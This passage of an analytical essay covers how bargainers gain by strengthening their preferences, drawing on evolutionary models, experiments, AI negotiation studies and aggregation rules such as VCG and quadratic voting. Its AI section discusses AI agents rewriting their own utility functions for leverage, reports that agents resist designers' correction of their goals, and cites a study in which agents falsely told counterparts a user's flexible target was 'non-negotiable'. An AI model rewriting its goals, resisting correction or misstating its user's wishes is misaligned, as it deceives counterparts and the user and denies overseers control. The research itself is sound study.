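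Comparing utilities from before and after the race can hide this loss, because they are on different scales. If the partners' utilities have doubled, the quarter of the prize that each has left gives a utility of one half, the same as half the prize gave before the race. But half the prize would now give a utility of one, so each partner gets only half the utility they could have had.

Stalemate is usually a loss on every measure too. In the game of Chicken, Ada and Ben each valued their own favourite deal at 4 and the other's at 1. Suppose both really come to care only about their own favourite, and the talks fail. A coin toss between the two favourites would have been worth 2.5 to each by their original preferences and 2 by their adopted ones, while failing to agree is worth 0 by both.

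The exception is when the agents come to hate each other's favourite instead of being indifferent to it. A liar might have to claim to value the other's favourite at −8 and the compromise at −4 under a rule that allows lotteries. If both agents actually adopt those values, the coin toss is worth −2 to each, and no deal or lottery would make both better off. The stalemate is then no longer a mistake by their adopted preferences, but they have still given up a compromise worth 3 to each by their original ones.

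Other losses depend much more on whether we measure them by the original or the adopted preferences. When two regions sent delegates who were too keen on roads, spending doubled and their voters were worse off. If the voters had come to want roads twice as much, the larger budget would be exactly right by their new preferences. When Ada concentrated on the post of director and lost the site, it went to Ben, who originally cared less about it than she did but cared more by the weights they ended up with.

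Whether value drift is a loss is disputed. Ada now wants only fruit, and she spends her budget perfectly according to her adopted preferences. To count the missing flowers as a loss, we have to give some weight to what she used to want, or to some independent reason why flowers are good for her.

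## Does competition push toughness to the limit or stop it short?

Evolutionary models of bargaining measure success by material payoff, such as money, food or territory, so there is no need to choose between original and adopted preferences as the standard. Agents act on their preferences, but their success depends on what they earn, whether or not they wanted it. Preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common, because children inherit them or because people copy those who do well.

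The agents in these models really have different preferences, but none changed its own for strategic reasons. A stubborn agent can prosper without knowing that its stubbornness helps, so a population can drift into a preference race without any agent deciding to join. All gains and losses in this section are material.

### Why toughness may stop part way

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, start from experiments suggesting that people become tough when they have to hold their ground against someone else. For example, people tend to ask more for something they own than they would have paid for it. Heifetz and Segev show that such a bias can survive if opponents can see it, because opponents then adjust their behaviour, which may raise the tough bargainer's earnings. For a class of bargaining mechanisms, everyone in the population ends up moderately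 tough.

A simple model, not theirs, shows why toughness might stop part way. Ada and Ben meet to divide a pie of size *S*, which can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Each has a bottom line, *a* for Ada and *b* for Ben, and acts as though walking away were worth that much, although it is really worth nothing. They make a deal only if the pie covers both bottom lines. Each then takes their own bottom line and half of what remains, so Ada gets

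*a* + (*S* − *a* − *b*)/2 = (*S* + *a* − *b*)/2.

Raising her bottom line by 0.1 gives her another 0.05 in every deal, but it also rules out some deals. Averaged over all sizes of pie, she earns

[1 − (*a* + *b*)²]/4 + (*a* − *b*)(1 − *a* − *b*)/2.

If both bottom lines are 0, each partner earns 1/4. If Ben's stays at 0, Ada does best with a bottom line of 1/3, which raises her earnings to 1/3 and cuts his to 1/9. A little toughness helps her because the first deals she loses are over tiny pies worth almost nothing to her, but as she gets tougher, she starts to lose more valuable deals.

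If Ben's bottom line is *b*, Ada's best bottom line is (1 − *b*)/3, so she should be less tough when Ben is tougher. In a large population whose members meet at random, bottom lines settle at 1/4. At that point, an agent with any other bottom line would earn less. Half of all meetings then end without a deal, and everyone earns 3/16, a quarter less than if they all had a bottom line of 0.

The result changes if a failed meeting also does damage, as a strike or a fight does. The next table shows where the population settles if each failure does damage *d* to each agent.

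| Cost of a failure, *d* | Bottom line | Meetings that fail | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 50% | 0.19 |
| 1/4 | 1/8 | 25% | 0.17 |
| 1/2 | 0 | none | 0.25 |

Agents become less tough when failures do more harm, but they don't always end up better off. When *d* is 1/4, half as many meetings fail as when *d* is 0, yet average earnings are lower because each failure does more harm. The failures don't stop altogether until *d* reaches 1/2.

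Little and Zeitzoff (2017) found a similar trade-off in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, which lets evolution shape how much people or states like conflict. Being "irrationally" tough brings better bargains but more wasteful conflict. They conclude that the evolved biases inevitably lead to conflict, whereas in the simple model a high enough *d* prevents it.

### When opponents can't see toughness

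Ada's bottom line wins her a larger share only because Ben knows about it. If he can't see it, he has to treat her like anyone else. Suppose everyone offers an equal split. With a bottom line of 1/4, Ada turns down every pie smaller than 1/2 and gets nothing from it. She earns 3/16 on average, while more accommodating people earn 1/4, so her toughness would die out.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that selection eliminates all tough behaviour in this game as long as the proposer can't directly observe the responder's commitment to reject low offers.

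Poulsen also studied a two-stage version of the game in which both players name the share they want. In that version, tough behaviour survives and almost all of the surplus may be wasted. Rasmusen's one-stage game, in which players randomise between a large and a small demand, shows how the waste can get so large. Suppose that, instead of randomising, 98 out of every 99 agents always demand 99% of the pie and the other always demands 1%. Both types then earn 1% on average, so neither displaces the other, and 98% of the surplus is lost.

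A newcomer who demanded half wouldn't do any better, because they would reach a deal only with the rare modest agents and would earn about 0.5% on average. Nobody in this example can see how greedy a partner is, so toughness can survive without being visible. The greedy agents last because so many others are greedy that demanding less wouldn't earn them more. But a population where everyone demands half is also stable, so the outcome depends on where the population starts.

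### Refusing a deal to hurt a rival

Toughness can spread even if it never wins a better offer. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) consider a small population of *n* players, such as the governments of neighbouring states. The players meet in random pairs, and each pair gets a fixed proposal for dividing a prize worth 1. They can accept the proposal or reject it and risk a fight. In a fight, each player's chance of winning depends on strength and spending, and the spending comes out of their payoff.

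If two equally strong players care only about their own payoffs, a fight works like the earlier contest over a divisible prize and leaves each with 1/4 on average. They should therefore accept any share of at least 1/4. But selection depends on how well a player does compared with others, and one way to get ahead of a rival is to make the rival poorer. Konrad and Morath show that the smallest share that evolved preferences accept is

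*n*/[4(*n* − 1)].

The next table shows how this depends on the size of the population. The third column assumes that every possible division is equally likely.

| Players in the population | Smallest share accepted | Divisions that at least one player rejects | Each player's payoff from a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | all but the equal split | 0 |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 28% | 56% | 0.22 |
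| Very many | 25% | 50% | 0.25 |

With two players, one who is offered 45% of the prize refuses it. In the fight that may follow, each spends half the prize's value, and together they use up the whole prize. The player who refused has given up 45%, but the rival has lost 55%, so they end up equal. In a large population, hurting one rival barely improves a player's standing among all the others, and evolved preferences become the same as ordinary self-interest.

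Stronger players demand more. Let *b* be a player's strength and 1 − *b* the rival's. A player who cares only about their own payoff accepts any share of at least *b*², but evolved preferences require

*b*[1 + (*n* − 2)*b*]/(*n* − 1).

Self-interest should lead a player twice as strong as the rival to accept a 44% share. In a population of four, evolved preferences make that player hold out for 52% and reject an equal split.

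The proposal in this model is fixed before anyone responds, so it makes no difference whether players can see how tough their rivals are. Konrad and Morath note that selection among states could work through governments imitating those that did better. They suggest the Italian city-state wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries as an example of a conflict with few players. A government would be under less pressure to harm its neighbours if it copied whichever state in the world gained most in absolute terms.

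### When caring about rivals pays

In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997) ask when wanting to beat others also makes an agent richer. In their games, some players care only about their own material payoff, while others also care about how it compares with the average.

Ada and Ben each run a firm and choose how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If each firm maximises its own profit, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If Ben's firm instead maximises its own profit minus a third of Ada's, it raises its output to 4.8. This lowers the price, so Ada does best to cut her output to 3.6. The table shows the profits, with Ada's first.

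| | Ben cares only about profit | Ben also wants to beat Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cares only about profit | 16, 16 | 13.0, 17.3 |
| Ada also wants to beat Ben | 17.3, 13.0 | 13.5, 13.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the race stops once each firm subtracts a third of the other's profit, because neither could then earn more by subtracting a larger or smaller fraction. Their customers benefit, since the price falls from 4 to 3.

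Koçkesen and colleagues prove that in any duopoly of this kind, under standard assumptions about demand and costs, a firm that cares about relative profit earns more than one that doesn't. They also show that an owner who appoints a manager will make the manager care at least somewhat about relative profit. The second result requires the other firm to know the manager's contract, an assumption they acknowledge critics have questioned.

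They find the same advantage over rivals when players respond in kind, as when firms that sell different products compete on price. But a firm can earn more than its rival and still earn less than it would have if both cared only about profit. Suppose each firm sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus the other's price. If both care only about profit, they charge 4 and earn 32 each. If Ben's firm again subtracts a third of Ada's profit, he cuts his price to about 3.65 and she cuts hers to about 3.91. He then earns 31.4 and she earns 30.6.

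Whether Ben's preferences spread depends on the size of the population. If he and Ada are the only two firms, his preferences spread because he earns more than she does. If there are many pairs, his preferences die out because ordinary firms in other pairs earn 32. He would do slightly better to put a small positive weight on Ada's profit, since she would then raise her price too. The evolutionary argument in the paper assumes that everyone in the population plays together, so each player's rivals are also its competitors for survival. Koçkesen and colleagues point out that even altruistic preferences can survive in models where agents meet in random pairs.

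The desire to beat others can also fail in games like Chicken. In one of the paper's examples, two players get 10 each if both are peaceful and 1 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 15 and the other gets 5. A player who wants to be ahead may still back down against an aggressive opponent, because 5 is much better than 1. The opponent, who cares only about their own payoff, then gets three times as much. Competitive preferences help in Chicken only if they are strong enough to make a player prefer mutual aggression to backing down, or if the opponent backs down first because of them.

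### Delegates and visible commitments in the laboratory

In the experiment in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), people playing firm owners rarely gave their managers an incentive to compete aggressively, although theory predicts that they would. Two firms competed by choosing output, and each owner could reward a manager for profit alone or add a bonus for sales, which gives the manager a reason to produce more. Choosing profit alone made sense, because an aggressive manager is valuable to an owner only if the other firm's manager responds by producing less, and managers with different contracts didn't behave as the theory predicts.

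Delegates can also be more cautious than theory predicts. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, found that when players' best responses moved in the same direction, as in the pricing example, principals did not give their agents cooperative incentives. The agents cooperated more than predicted without them, which may be why the principals did not offer them.

In an ultimatum game that Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) studied in *Strategic delegation*, proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was required or optional. Schelling's explanation doesn't cover this gain, because the delegate couldn't serve as a commitment. When a responder used a delegate and the proposer couldn't observe the delegation, the responder's share fell, because people expected the delegate to accept tougher offers. Chlaß and Miettinen report that responders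 in the same experiment did benefit from delegates whose incentives the proposer could see.

Their own experiment on commitment also lets us compare hidden and visible toughness, because proposers couldn't see the responder's minimum in the ordinary game. The 288 participants, 96 in each version, played 16 rounds and met a new opponent each time. In the version where only responders could commit, their visible minimums in the last round were about 2.7 euros higher than the hidden ones in the ordinary game, out of a total of 12 euros, and they earned about 2.3 euros more.

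The hidden minimums also fell as participants gained experience, while the visible ones rose slightly. This roughly fits Poulsen's result for the ultimatum game, although the participants were learning over a single session and their preferences weren't evolving. Since the visible minimums stayed near an equal split, a concern for fairness may have limited toughness before the risk of breakdown did.

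The other side learns little from seeing a threat that is easy to withdraw. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum share and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers could see both, and they conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the threat credible. But many responders set the penalty too low.

Toughness may hurt people who are already competitive. In *Bargaining and the Role of Negotiators' Competitiveness* (Keser, Müller and colleagues, 2018), responders could request a share before the proposer made an offer. Highly competitive responders asked for too much, received lower offers and earned less. Highly competitive proposers also earned less, because they made low offers that responders often rejected. Since responders can still accept less than they requested, a proposer who dislikes a greedy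 request can make a worse offer instead of giving way.

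## Are AI agents likely to enter such a race?

Selection and imitation can make a population tougher without anyone intending it. An AI agent might also make itself tougher on purpose if it could rewrite the software its preferences depend on, and in theory it would sometimes have good reason to. So far, the toughness of AI negotiators has come from training and people's instructions. There seems to be no documented case of an AI changing its own preferences to gain bargaining power.

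### Why an AI might rewrite its preferences

Suppose two AI agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. Both care only about money, and they would normally take $50 each. Then one rewrites its utility function so that it would rather have no deal than a share below $80. If the other agent can see this, it does better by accepting $20 than by getting nothing. The first agent has then gained $30 by its original preferences.

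An agent that wants only money can get more of it by rewriting its utility function to want something else, because the other agent responds to that function as well as to what the first agent does. This can seem paradoxical, since an agent that wants only money already does whatever brings in the most. But rewriting the function is one of the things it can do to bring in more.

Strengthening its own preferences helps an AI only if the AI depends on how others treat it and they can observe at least part of its utility function. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no reason to do so.

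The same logic applies to promises, threats and blackmail. An AI that would hate to break its word can get a favour now by promising a reward later, and there is little point in blackmailing an AI that would hate to give in. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an agent might adopt a taste for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, to deter attackers. AIs may even be under pressure to make such changes, because if everyone knows that an AI could make itself honest and it doesn't, they may suspect that it plans to lie.

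But several of these changes would make an agent easier to deal with. Two AIs might each adopt some of the other's goals, for example, so that they can trust each other as allies. Fierce competition could in principle push AIs to give up nearly everything they originally wanted in order to influence others. If those others want reliable partners, though, the AIs would become more reliable without becoming more stubborn. So an AI may well have reason to change its preferences, but whether it should strengthen them depends on what the others reward.

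A partly observable rewrite may not be enough either. Suppose the other agent notices it with probability *v* and otherwise offers the usual $50. The rewritten agent really prefers no deal to $50, so it turns that offer down. The rewrite is worth $80 × *v* on average, which exceeds $50 only if *v* is above 5/8. An agent that merely claims to need $80 can still take the $50 when it isn't believed, so bluffing is worthwhile even if it rarely works, unless the other side punishes it. Where AI agents can't inspect each other very well, we should expect them to exaggerate before they modify themselves.

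If both agents rewrite themselves, both get nothing, as in the earlier game of Chicken. In a large population whose members can see each other's preferences, tough and flexible agents do equally well when 60% are tough. At that point, 36% of meetings fail and agents make $32 on average, compared with $50 if nobody had changed.

An AI could also leave its own preferences alone and launch a separate program that insists on $80. This would avoid the later losses that come with value drift, but the other side must believe that the AI won't overrule the program. Segendorff's nations faced the same problem. Self-modification is most attractive when the other side wouldn't believe this.

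### Why an AI might refuse to

Omohundro also gave the standard reason to expect the opposite. An agent's goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues it, so a capable agent should protect its goals from change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a theorem and worked out when it fails.

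Everitt and colleagues model an agent that, at each step, chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will use from the next step on. It then receives an observation. Its choices depend on how it evaluates the future, and they compare three kinds of agent that do this differently.

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so it does best to adopt a function that gives every outcome the highest possible value. This change of preferences would make it a weak bargainer, because any offer would satisfy it, though it might fight hard against anything that threatened its survival.

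An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but doesn't realise that changing the function will change how it acts. It is indifferent to modifying itself and may do so by accident.

A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts what its modified self would do. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent changes itself only in ways that keep its behavior optimal by the original function. One of their examples is a chess program that finds a bug it could use to give itself the maximum score forever. A realistic program doesn't use the bug, because afterward it would no longer try to win at chess.

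The proof compares successors. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse, by the agent's current utility function, after some possible observation. The change doesn't affect the probability of any observation, and the successor does no better after any of the others. Choosing it would therefore lower the agent's expected utility, so the agent chooses a different successor.

The comparison assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption mainly technical and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals are secure. It fits chess, where the program's preferences don't change how the pieces move. But in a negotiation, the agent observes the other side's offer, which may well depend on the agent's preferences. The next table shows what the first agent gets from the $100.

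| | The other agent can't see its preferences | The other agent can see them |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its preferences | $50 | $50 |
| It comes to refuse less than $80 | $0 | $80 |

In the first column, the assumption holds and a realistic agent declines to change. In the second, the assumption fails and the same agent, still judging by its original function, makes the change, so the theorem doesn't settle the strategic case. The argument for rewriting one's preferences even assumes an agent much like the realistic one, which weighs the other side's response against everything its modified self will later do. Such an agent would reject a change like Ada's in the garden example, which lost her more at the market than it gained her in the bargain.

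A realistic agent would also foresee further changes to its preferences, such as the partners' yearly cuts in the weight they give to flowers. It would consider the effect of all the later cuts before making the first, and might make the first only if it also adopted a rule against later changes that are bad by its original preferences. An agent that failed to anticipate later changes could end up working against what it first wanted.

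Everitt and colleagues point out that realistic agents will resist when their designers try to correct their utility functions. If an AI strengthened its own preferences, its developer might therefore struggle to weaken them again.

### Changing preferences and proving it

Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate an agent's powers in their model by letting it modify itself in any way at any time. The language models behind today's negotiating agents have much less freedom. Their tendencies come from billions of numerical weights that the developer sets during training, and a language model normally cannot edit its weights while it negotiates. It can write itself notes or instructions, but these are more like resolutions than new preferences, and it can drop them.

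Proving a change to others is harder still. One suggestion is for AIs to submit their code to a shared program that would reveal only their utility functions. That might work for software that stores its utility function in a readable form. Language models don't, and researchers have no accepted way to extract one from their weights. Other agents have to judge a model's preferences mostly by its behaviour, which can mislead them.

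Other agents also need to know that an AI's change in preferences will last. Since an AI would rather appear to have changed than really change, they have reason to suspect a hidden mechanism that restores its old preferences. With ordinary software, they have an even simpler reason for doubt, because the owner can replace the stubborn program with a more flexible one. A negotiator that knows this can wait for the owner to give in.

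Both obstacles are much smaller for people who deploy AI agents. A user can change an agent's instructions in a minute, and a developer can train a model to bargain harder. Each is appointing a delegate, in the sense used above. The developer's change has a broader effect because it applies to every negotiation the model enters, while an instruction usually covers one task. Neither change requires the AI to alter its own preferences for strategic reasons.

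### When one machine serves several people

A race also needs a shared decision that responds to how strongly the parties feel. AI systems might create more of these decisions. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied a machine that acts for several players, such as a robot that belongs to a couple or an AI system that two nations deploy together. If the players agree about how the world works, any efficient machine maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Critch proved that if they disagree, an efficient machine must use each player's own beliefs to judge what is good for that player, and must give more weight over time to players whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

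In his example, Alice and Bob's robot is about to find a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27, so both prefer this second policy, which amounts to a bet.

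Critch left open whether players would have an incentive to be honest with a machine that has to learn their beliefs and utilities. They might exaggerate how well they could do without a deal, or misstate their beliefs so that the machine's decisions seem to matter more to them. In the cake example, suppose the robot starts with equal weights and accepts whatever the players report. If Alice multiplies her utilities by five, she still gets the whole cake when it looks red, and the robot splits it when it looks green. She then expects 29 by her original preferences, and Bob expects 18. If Bob does the same, the changes cancel and both expect 27 again.

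Lying about beliefs does more damage. Alice can also get 29 by claiming that red and green are equally likely. The next table shows what each player expects given their true beliefs and preferences, with Alice first.

| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice claims 50–50 | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

The players face a prisoner's dilemma. If both lie about their beliefs, the robot infers that they have nothing to bet on and always splits the cake. Rescaling their utilities to run from 0 to 1 would not help, because both already have the same range, 0 to 30. Critch's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the players know each other's beliefs, which leaves the problem to whatever procedure the machine uses to learn those beliefs. The players could all be people, with an AI system serving only as the aggregation rule.

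### What happens when AI negotiators are tough

Users and developers have less reason to make their agents tougher if tougher agents close fewer deals. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now rather old OpenAI model. Every agent played every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer.

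Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade one issue for another, they also earned more points and created more joint value. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents claimed less for themselves and dominant agents claimed more. Warm agents also didn't create significantly more value in those deals, so their advantage came mainly from avoiding failed talks. Rasmusen's model of toughness has the same trade-off between reaching a deal and claiming more of it. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

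Aggressive instructions made no clear difference in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller, weaker Haiku 4.5, and negotiated without checking back with anyone. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Sellers who had asked for an aggressive style got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no significant effect on prices. The instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

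The choice of model mattered more. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. If this holds elsewhere, people may compete to have the most capable agent before they compete to have the most stubborn one. But the experiment was small and participants chose their own styles, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from aggression. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which outcomes still varied substantially depending on which person the agent represented.

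Some models bargain hard without being told to. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) compared several models in negotiations where both buyer and seller could gain from a deal. As a seller, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded slowly and took 72.6% of the gains when it reached a deal. It did so 91.7% of the time, the lowest rate of any seller. If the deals it missed were worth about as much as the others, it still took two thirds of all the available gains. Splitting the gains evenly and never missing a deal would have been better for it only if its hard bargaining had lost more than 30% of deals. A developer who cared only about the seller would have little reason to make the model concede more readily.

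As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while other sellers opened at around twice theirs. It still closed most of its deals because it made concessions later in the negotiation. A high opening offer is therefore a poor sign that an agent has hardened.

In other cases, toughness loses the deal entirely. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) describes a "refuser" style of negotiating, in which an agent starts high and breaks off when the other side doesn't meet its threshold. In one example, a seller running on GPT-4o-mini could accept as little as 30.9, and the buyer would pay up to 51.6. The seller said it couldn't go below its minimum and got no deal, although any price between those two limits would have suited both.

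The risk of breakdown also varies greatly between models. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies negotiations among several agents, some of which are hardened by instruction. They are told to hold out for more than their disagreement point and to concede only once the others seem unlikely to offer more. In the baseline runs, agreement rates ranged from 41.5% for xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast, when it reasoned before answering, to 99.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, when it didn't. But the rate of agreements in which an agent accepted less than its disagreement point was 67.8% for GPT-5.4-Mini and zero for Grok. Some AI negotiators would evidently do better if they were a little tougher.

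These results mostly concern one tough agent among others of various kinds, so they are better evidence of the temptation to join a race than of how the race ends. *AgreeMate* (2024) includes a sample transcript in which a small model plays both an aggressive buyer and an aggressive seller. The model made reasonable concessions at first, then repeated itself and struggled to adapt once the talks had stalled. A transcript from a weak model is little evidence of how two capable agents would manage.

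### Agents that harden their users' preferences

AI negotiators sometimes overstate their users' demands without being told to. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight recent models. In some runs the agent got a written description of its user's preferences, and in others it could consult the user, played by another model, during the talks. The researchers counted how often agents presented a flexible preference to the other side as a fixed limit.

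Agents did this in 2.9% of runs without a user and in 17.4% of runs with one. In one case the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent still told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

The agent misreported someone else's preferences without changing its own, so this only resembles hardening. It also gained very little. How often agents did this correlated only weakly with their payouts (0.08). One likely reason is that the other side couldn't check the claim. Similarly, in the evolutionary models, toughness doesn't win better offers when opponents can't see it.

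Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7% more on average. They also made smaller concessions in most games and more demanding opening offers in some. The gains were largest when the agents bargained over a single price or a split of $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Pan and colleagues found no significant gain in the two games where agents divided several kinds of goods. Only one side had a user in these comparisons. If both sides had one, much of the advantage would probably disappear, because they couldn't both get a larger share of the same $100.

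Experiments like these assign agents goals and study how the agents pursue them. They can show an agent bluffing or ignoring its instructions, but they aren't designed to test whether it would rewrite its goals if it could. The lack of observed self-modification is therefore weak evidence about what more capable agents would do.

### Exaggerated feedback in training

People could also start a preference race while an AI system is in training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people called labelers compare or rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. When labelers disagree, the training method in effect aggregates their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier research showing that standard methods implicitly use the Borda count, a voting rule that gives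 an option one point for each option ranked below it. The paper warns that labelers may misreport their preferences to steer the model toward their own goals.

A simple case shows the temptation. Two labelers rank a frank answer, a cautious answer and a useless one. Each answer gets 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. One labeler ranks the frank answer first and the other ranks the cautious one first, but both rank the useless answer last.

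| | Frank | Cautious | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The first labeler ranks the cautious answer last | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Each ranks the other's favourite last | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first labeler gets the frank answer chosen by pretending to find the cautious answer worse than the useless one. If the second labeler pretends the same about the frank answer, all three answers tie. Each labeler has then reported a stronger dislike of the other's favourite than they actually have, and the model may learn something neither of them wants.

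An incentive to exaggerate isn't evidence that labelers do it, and exaggeration would be hard to detect from the ratings alone. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give feedback without holding any settled opinion, or make one up on the spot. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings can therefore be badly distorted even if nobody is trying to influence the model.

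## Which decision rules remove the gain from stronger preferences?

Anyone who builds a machine that serves several people, or a training method that combines many people's ratings, has to choose an aggregation rule, and could choose one under which strengthening a preference brings no advantage. Most remedies stop only one or two of inflation, concentration and hardening. Those that stop all three have serious drawbacks or need information that is hard to get.

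### Rescaling

Putting every utility function on the same scale stops only inflation, as the example of the two founders showed. Relative utilitarianism sets a common scale by giving all the functions the same range. A rule could instead give them the same variance, a measure of how widely an agent's utilities spread around their average.

In the example of the firm, Ada values the site, the director and the name at 5, 3 and 2, and Ben values them at 1, 4 and 5. Fixing the range fixes the sum of each partner's three numbers. Fixing the variance fixes the sum of the squares of those numbers, if all eight ways of dividing the matters count equally. An agent gains less by concentrating its weight on one matter when the variance is fixed. If it cares equally about three matters and then puts everything on one of them, it triples its weight there under a fixed range, but multiplies it by only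 1.7 under a fixed variance. Ada can still gain by presenting 3, 5 and 2. The sum of her squares remains 38, and she wins the director as well as the site.

Rescaling doesn't remove the gain from hardening either. In the earlier example, three deals were worth 4, 3 and 1 to Ada and 1, 3 and 4 to Ben. If Ada lowers her values for the compromise and Ben's favourite to 0, her scale still runs from 0 to 4, so rescaling changes nothing and relative utilitarianism picks her favourite. Rescaling is easy and needs no money, but it ignores real differences in how much is at stake.

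Very few rules stop all three without using money. In a comment on *Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022), which discusses how two traders should divide the gains from a deal, Tom Shlomi summarises a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. According to the theorem, any rule that is immune to lying amounts to a lottery over rules in which a single person decides and rules in which only two outcomes are possible. If Ada and Ben drew lots for who decides, each would get 2.5 on average instead of the 3 they get from the compromise. Rules with payments can avoid this restriction because they can assume that everybody prefers more money to less, while the theorem lets agents have any preferences at all.

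### Paying for the harm to others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism picks the outcome with the largest total reported value and charges each agent the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total reported value. Suppose the partners' values for the site, the director and the name are in thousands of dollars. Without Ada, Ben would get everything, worth 10 to him. If both report their values honestly, he gets only the director and the name, worth 9, so Ada pays 1. The table shows what happens if she strengthens her preferences in the ways described at the start.

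| Ada presents | She wins | She pays | Her net gain by original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original preferences | site | 1 | 4 |
| All numbers doubled | site, director | 5 | 3 |
| Two points moved from site to director | site, director | 5 | 3 |
| Nothing acceptable without site and director | site, director | 5 | 3 |

All three changes win her the director but leave her worse off, because she pays 4 for a post worth 3 to her. In general, Ada's net gain is the outcome's value to her, plus its value to Ben, minus the 10 he would have had without her. She can't affect the 10, so she does best when the rule maximises their true total value, which it does if she is honest. If Ben lies, the same argument applies with his reported values in place of his true ones.

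The drawback is that the money has to go to someone outside the firm. Ben pays 5, so the partners give up 6 of their total gain of 14. If Ada received Ben's payment, she could claim that the director was worth 3.9 to her instead of 3, and he would have to pay her 0.9 more.

Allies can also exaggerate together. Suppose two partners would each gain 10 from moving the office and a third would lose 40. If both claim to gain 50, the firm moves, and neither pays anything because the other's claim alone would have outweighed the 40.

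### Quadratic voting

Another way to charge for intensity is to sell votes. In quadratic voting, *v* votes cost *v*² dollars, so the first vote costs \$1, the second another \$3, the third \$5 and the fourth \$7. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) analyses this rule for a choice between two options.

Suppose each vote raises the chance of getting one's way by 10 percentage points. Someone who would gain \$60 from a plan then values each vote at \$6 and buys three. Two colleagues who would each lose \$20 value each vote at \$2 and buy one each. The plan passes by three votes to two. This is the right result because the \$60 gain exceeds the \$40 total loss, but a simple majority would have rejected the plan. If the supporter acted as though she cared more and bought five votes, she would pay \$16 more for two extra votes worth \$12 to her.

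The rising price keeps votes in proportion to how much each person has at stake. At a flat price of \$5 a vote, the supporter would buy as many as she could, and her colleagues would buy none.

The voters can also keep the money. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which each voter gets back the average of what the others paid. In the example, the supporter gets \$1 and her colleagues get \$5 each. Nobody's refund depends on their own votes, so it gives them no reason to buy more or fewer.

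The calculation assumes that every voter thinks a vote is equally likely to matter. Lalley and Weyl show that in equilibrium this is nearly true for most voters, though not exactly true, and that the expected inefficiency shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows. If voters lean one way on average, somebody with extreme opposing views may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that such a person exists is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters. The inefficiency is therefore small in a large electorate, but this result doesn't guarantee that it is small for two partners or a handful of AI agents.

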